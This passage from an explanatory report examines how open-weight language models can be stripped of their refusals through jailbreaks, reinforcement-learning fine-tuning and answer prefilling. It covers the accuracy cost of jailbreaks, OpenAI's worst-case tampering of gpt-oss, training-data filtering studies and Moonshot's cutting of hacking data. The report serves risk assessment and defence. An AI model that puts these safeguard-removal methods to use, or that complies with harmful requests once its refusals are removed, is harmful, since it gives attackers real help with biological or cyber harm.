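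The tax also varied with the type of question. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8 per cent on GPQA Diamond, which takes the most reasoning, and 12.0 per cent on WMDP-Bio, which mostly tests recall. In a preliminary test on a longer agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost an average of 40 per cent under some of the jailbreaks. The tax may therefore still protect against attackers who want a jailbroken model to do long, complicated work. Both patterns are uncertain because they rest on only five benchmarks and one agent task.

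### What the tax means for small open models

The study included no open models. If the trend from Opus to Haiku extends to open models less capable than Haiku, they would lose more than a third of their accuracy under the same jailbreaks. A high attack success rate (ASR) would then overstate the help an attacker gets, especially from elaborate attacks.

But someone attacking a small open model has little reason to use the same jailbreaks. Attackers developed many of the ciphers to hide harmful text from Anthropic's filters, and a downloaded model comes without such filters. A simpler jailbreak that reduces accuracy less will often be enough.

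An earlier study by Nikolić and colleagues, which the Anthropic team summarises, is more relevant to small models because it included open Llama 3.1 models. The jailbreak tax ranged from almost nothing for fine-tuning to over 90 per cent for attacks in which another model rewrites the request, such as PAIR. The tax is probably high for these attacks because rewriting changes the question, so the model no longer answers what the attacker wanted to know. PAIR was the most effective attack on Wang and colleagues' small models, but their judge counted attempts to comply as successes, so many of PAIR's successes may have been of little use to an attacker.

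Tampering can avoid the jailbreak tax because the attacker no longer needs to disguise the request, so the model can use its full ability to answer it. The tampered models in TamperBench, for example, gave harmful answers while keeping most of their general ability. The jailbreak tax is therefore a reason to discount ASRs from prompt attacks, but not to think that a small model's weights are safe to publish. Once refusals are gone, the model's own knowledge and skill limit the harm it can do.

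### OpenAI's worst-case test

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to estimate the harm an attacker could do with its gpt-oss models after removing their refusals, before it released the models in August 2025. The researchers used the 120-billion-parameter model because it was more capable than the 20-billion-parameter one.

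The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then did what this attacker might do, using OpenAI's own training methods:

- To remove refusals, they used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA.
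- To increase its ability in biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist questions. They also had another model insert errors into laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.
- To increase its hacking ability, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text.

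They compared the result with o3, then one of OpenAI's most capable models, and with three open models.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | About equal to all three |
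| Troubleshooting experiments | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |

What limited the model differed between the two subjects. In biology, refusals had hidden real ability, and most of the gain came from removing them and adding web search. The released model scored zero on the long answers about biological threats because it refused to give any, while the tampered model scored above the human experts' baseline.

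The original model never refused hacking tasks, so refusals were not hiding any ability. Extra training raised its score on professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures were general ones, such as wasting time, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. These results support the argument that a willing but unable model does little harm.

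OpenAI's safety framework rates a model's biology risk as "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the tampered model did not reach High in either subject. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, reviewed the method but did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

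The comparison probably understates what the other open models could do in the worst case, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune them. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since it wanted to publish the model. On the other hand, few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods.

### What has changed since August 2025

The hacking results no longer describe what open models can do. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 could turn partial access to a system into a complete attack. It adapted public techniques, built its own tools and diagnosed its own failures, skills of the kind gpt-oss lacked. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai considered its GLM-5.3 so good at exploiting security flaws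 that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

OpenAI's test compared one model with the best systems of mid-2025, and its conclusion does not extend to later open models. Kimi K3 shows how quickly a reassuring result about ability can become outdated, but it has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it does not show what a model that fits on a laptop can do today.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

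To keep a model harmless even after tampering, a developer could try to stop it from learning dangerous things in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on models with 6.9 billion parameters, well within the usual range for small models.

The team first made a list of terms linked to biological threats. They then ran a small classifier on every document containing at least two of these terms to determine whether to remove it. This filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more terms, which was about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training phase and 9 per cent in the final one. The team trained some models on filtered data and one on the full data, using the same total amount of text for each.

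The team measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that could be relevant to weapons but is fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the questions right, so the team dropped those that other models could answer from the answer options alone. In a second version, the team didn't show the model the options side by side, and checked which one it assigned the highest probability.

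In this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense were about the same as the unfiltered model's.

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subjects. The filtered models still resisted relearning it, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those defences, circuit breakers, but did not restore any of the filtered knowledge.

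Refusals are easy to remove because the knowledge they withhold is still in the model's weights. If the model never learned that knowledge, removing its refusals isn't enough, and the attacker has to teach the model the missing facts.

### What filtering leaves in place

Filtered models can still use dangerous information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave them a relevant scientific abstract, the models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The team points out that an attacker who can find the right text could also read it, which limits how much the model adds. A model that could combine and apply many such texts would add more.

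Filtering also does little against harms that need no special knowledge. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise facts from a small number of documents, but can develop a tendency to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests without seeing such documents. A model may even need to see some harmful text to recognise what it should refuse. If so, filtering can help with weapons but not with harassment, for which small models are already capable enough.

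The whole attack, at ten thousand steps, took only about 17 hours on two processors, and running it longer would cost little. The larger obstacle may be finding good training text. Creating the WMDP datasets cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to gather. A well-funded attacker could still gather it, though nobody knows how much text would be enough.

The models in the experiment were weaker than others of their size and had no chat training, and the tests were multiple-choice. Filtering may be less effective in more capable models, which could infer the missing facts from what they know.

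Partial filtering of training data may achieve little. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology, which roughly halved the text from several biological datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biological data OpenAI had not cut in this way. With refusals removed from both, the two models scored about the same on biology. A model can apparently learn most of a subject from half of the text, so a filter has to remove nearly all of it to be effective.

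### Moonshot's filtering of hacking data

Hacking is harder to filter out than biology because it overlaps with ordinary programming. Moonshot AI tried to filter it out in Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot noticed its model became better at exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. The company traced this to security material in a late stage of general training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the public release, it removed both but kept general programming tasks.

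Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to write a working exploit for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The table also includes two scores from the same test reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

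| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data cuts | 90.5% |

The new training raised Kimi's score by 47.7 points with filtering and would have raised it by 57.2 points without filtering, so filtering prevented only about a sixth of the increase. The rest must have come from other sources, most plausibly the model's better general programming and greater persistence on long tasks.

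Moonshot also started from a finished model. Kimi K3 could already solve a third of the tasks, and removing data from later training does not erase what a model has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning of pre-training, which may be one reason their results were so much stronger. They also removed factual knowledge, while Moonshot was trying to limit a skill that a model can build from harmless parts. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which reason matters more.

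An attacker could train the released Kimi on security tasks again, and Moonshot's comparison does not measure how quickly the model would regain the lost points. Moonshot also cannot rely on refusals to prevent misuse of the model's remaining ability, because FAR.AI got harmful help from the model on nearly every request it tested by supplying the start of each answer.

Moonshot defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The comparison uses the company's own test, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

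### As small models become more capable

Small models' lack of ability is only a temporary protection. In July 2025, as a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High risk in biology. Epoch AI estimates that models that can run on a single gaming card lag frontier models by 6 to 12 months. If that lag also applied to biology, the best small models would have caught up with ChatGPT Agent between January and July 2026.

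That calculation may be too pessimistic, because general scores are a poor guide to dangerous abilities. In NIST figures, DeepSeek R1 scored 87.5 on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test, slightly above gpt-oss at 85.5. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 16.7, against 49.5 for gpt-oss. A small model could match an older frontier system on general benchmarks and still be far worse at laboratory work or hacking.

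Training on a larger model's answers may also leave gaps in a model's skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 may have been weaker at hacking than at other tasks because it learned from Claude's answers, and Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. Moonshot's training on Claude's answers is only alleged, but the same gaps could appear in any small model distilled from a filtered system. This would delay the spread of dangerous skills without anyone deliberately filtering the training data. The delay would be shorter for hacking if most of the skill comes with general programming ability, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

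Better small models would weaken the argument because they would know more and, if Anthropic's trend holds for other families, lose less of their ability when someone jailbreaks them. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

Comparing each new model only with those already available can hide this change. OpenAI and Moonshot each justified a release partly by arguing that it would not push the frontier much further. Wallace and colleagues caution that a series of such releases could still reach a dangerous level, even if no single one makes a large difference. Small models pass this comparison especially easily because a larger and more capable open model nearly always exists. A developer therefore also needs to test what the small model can do after someone has removed its refusals, and to repeat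 the test for each generation.
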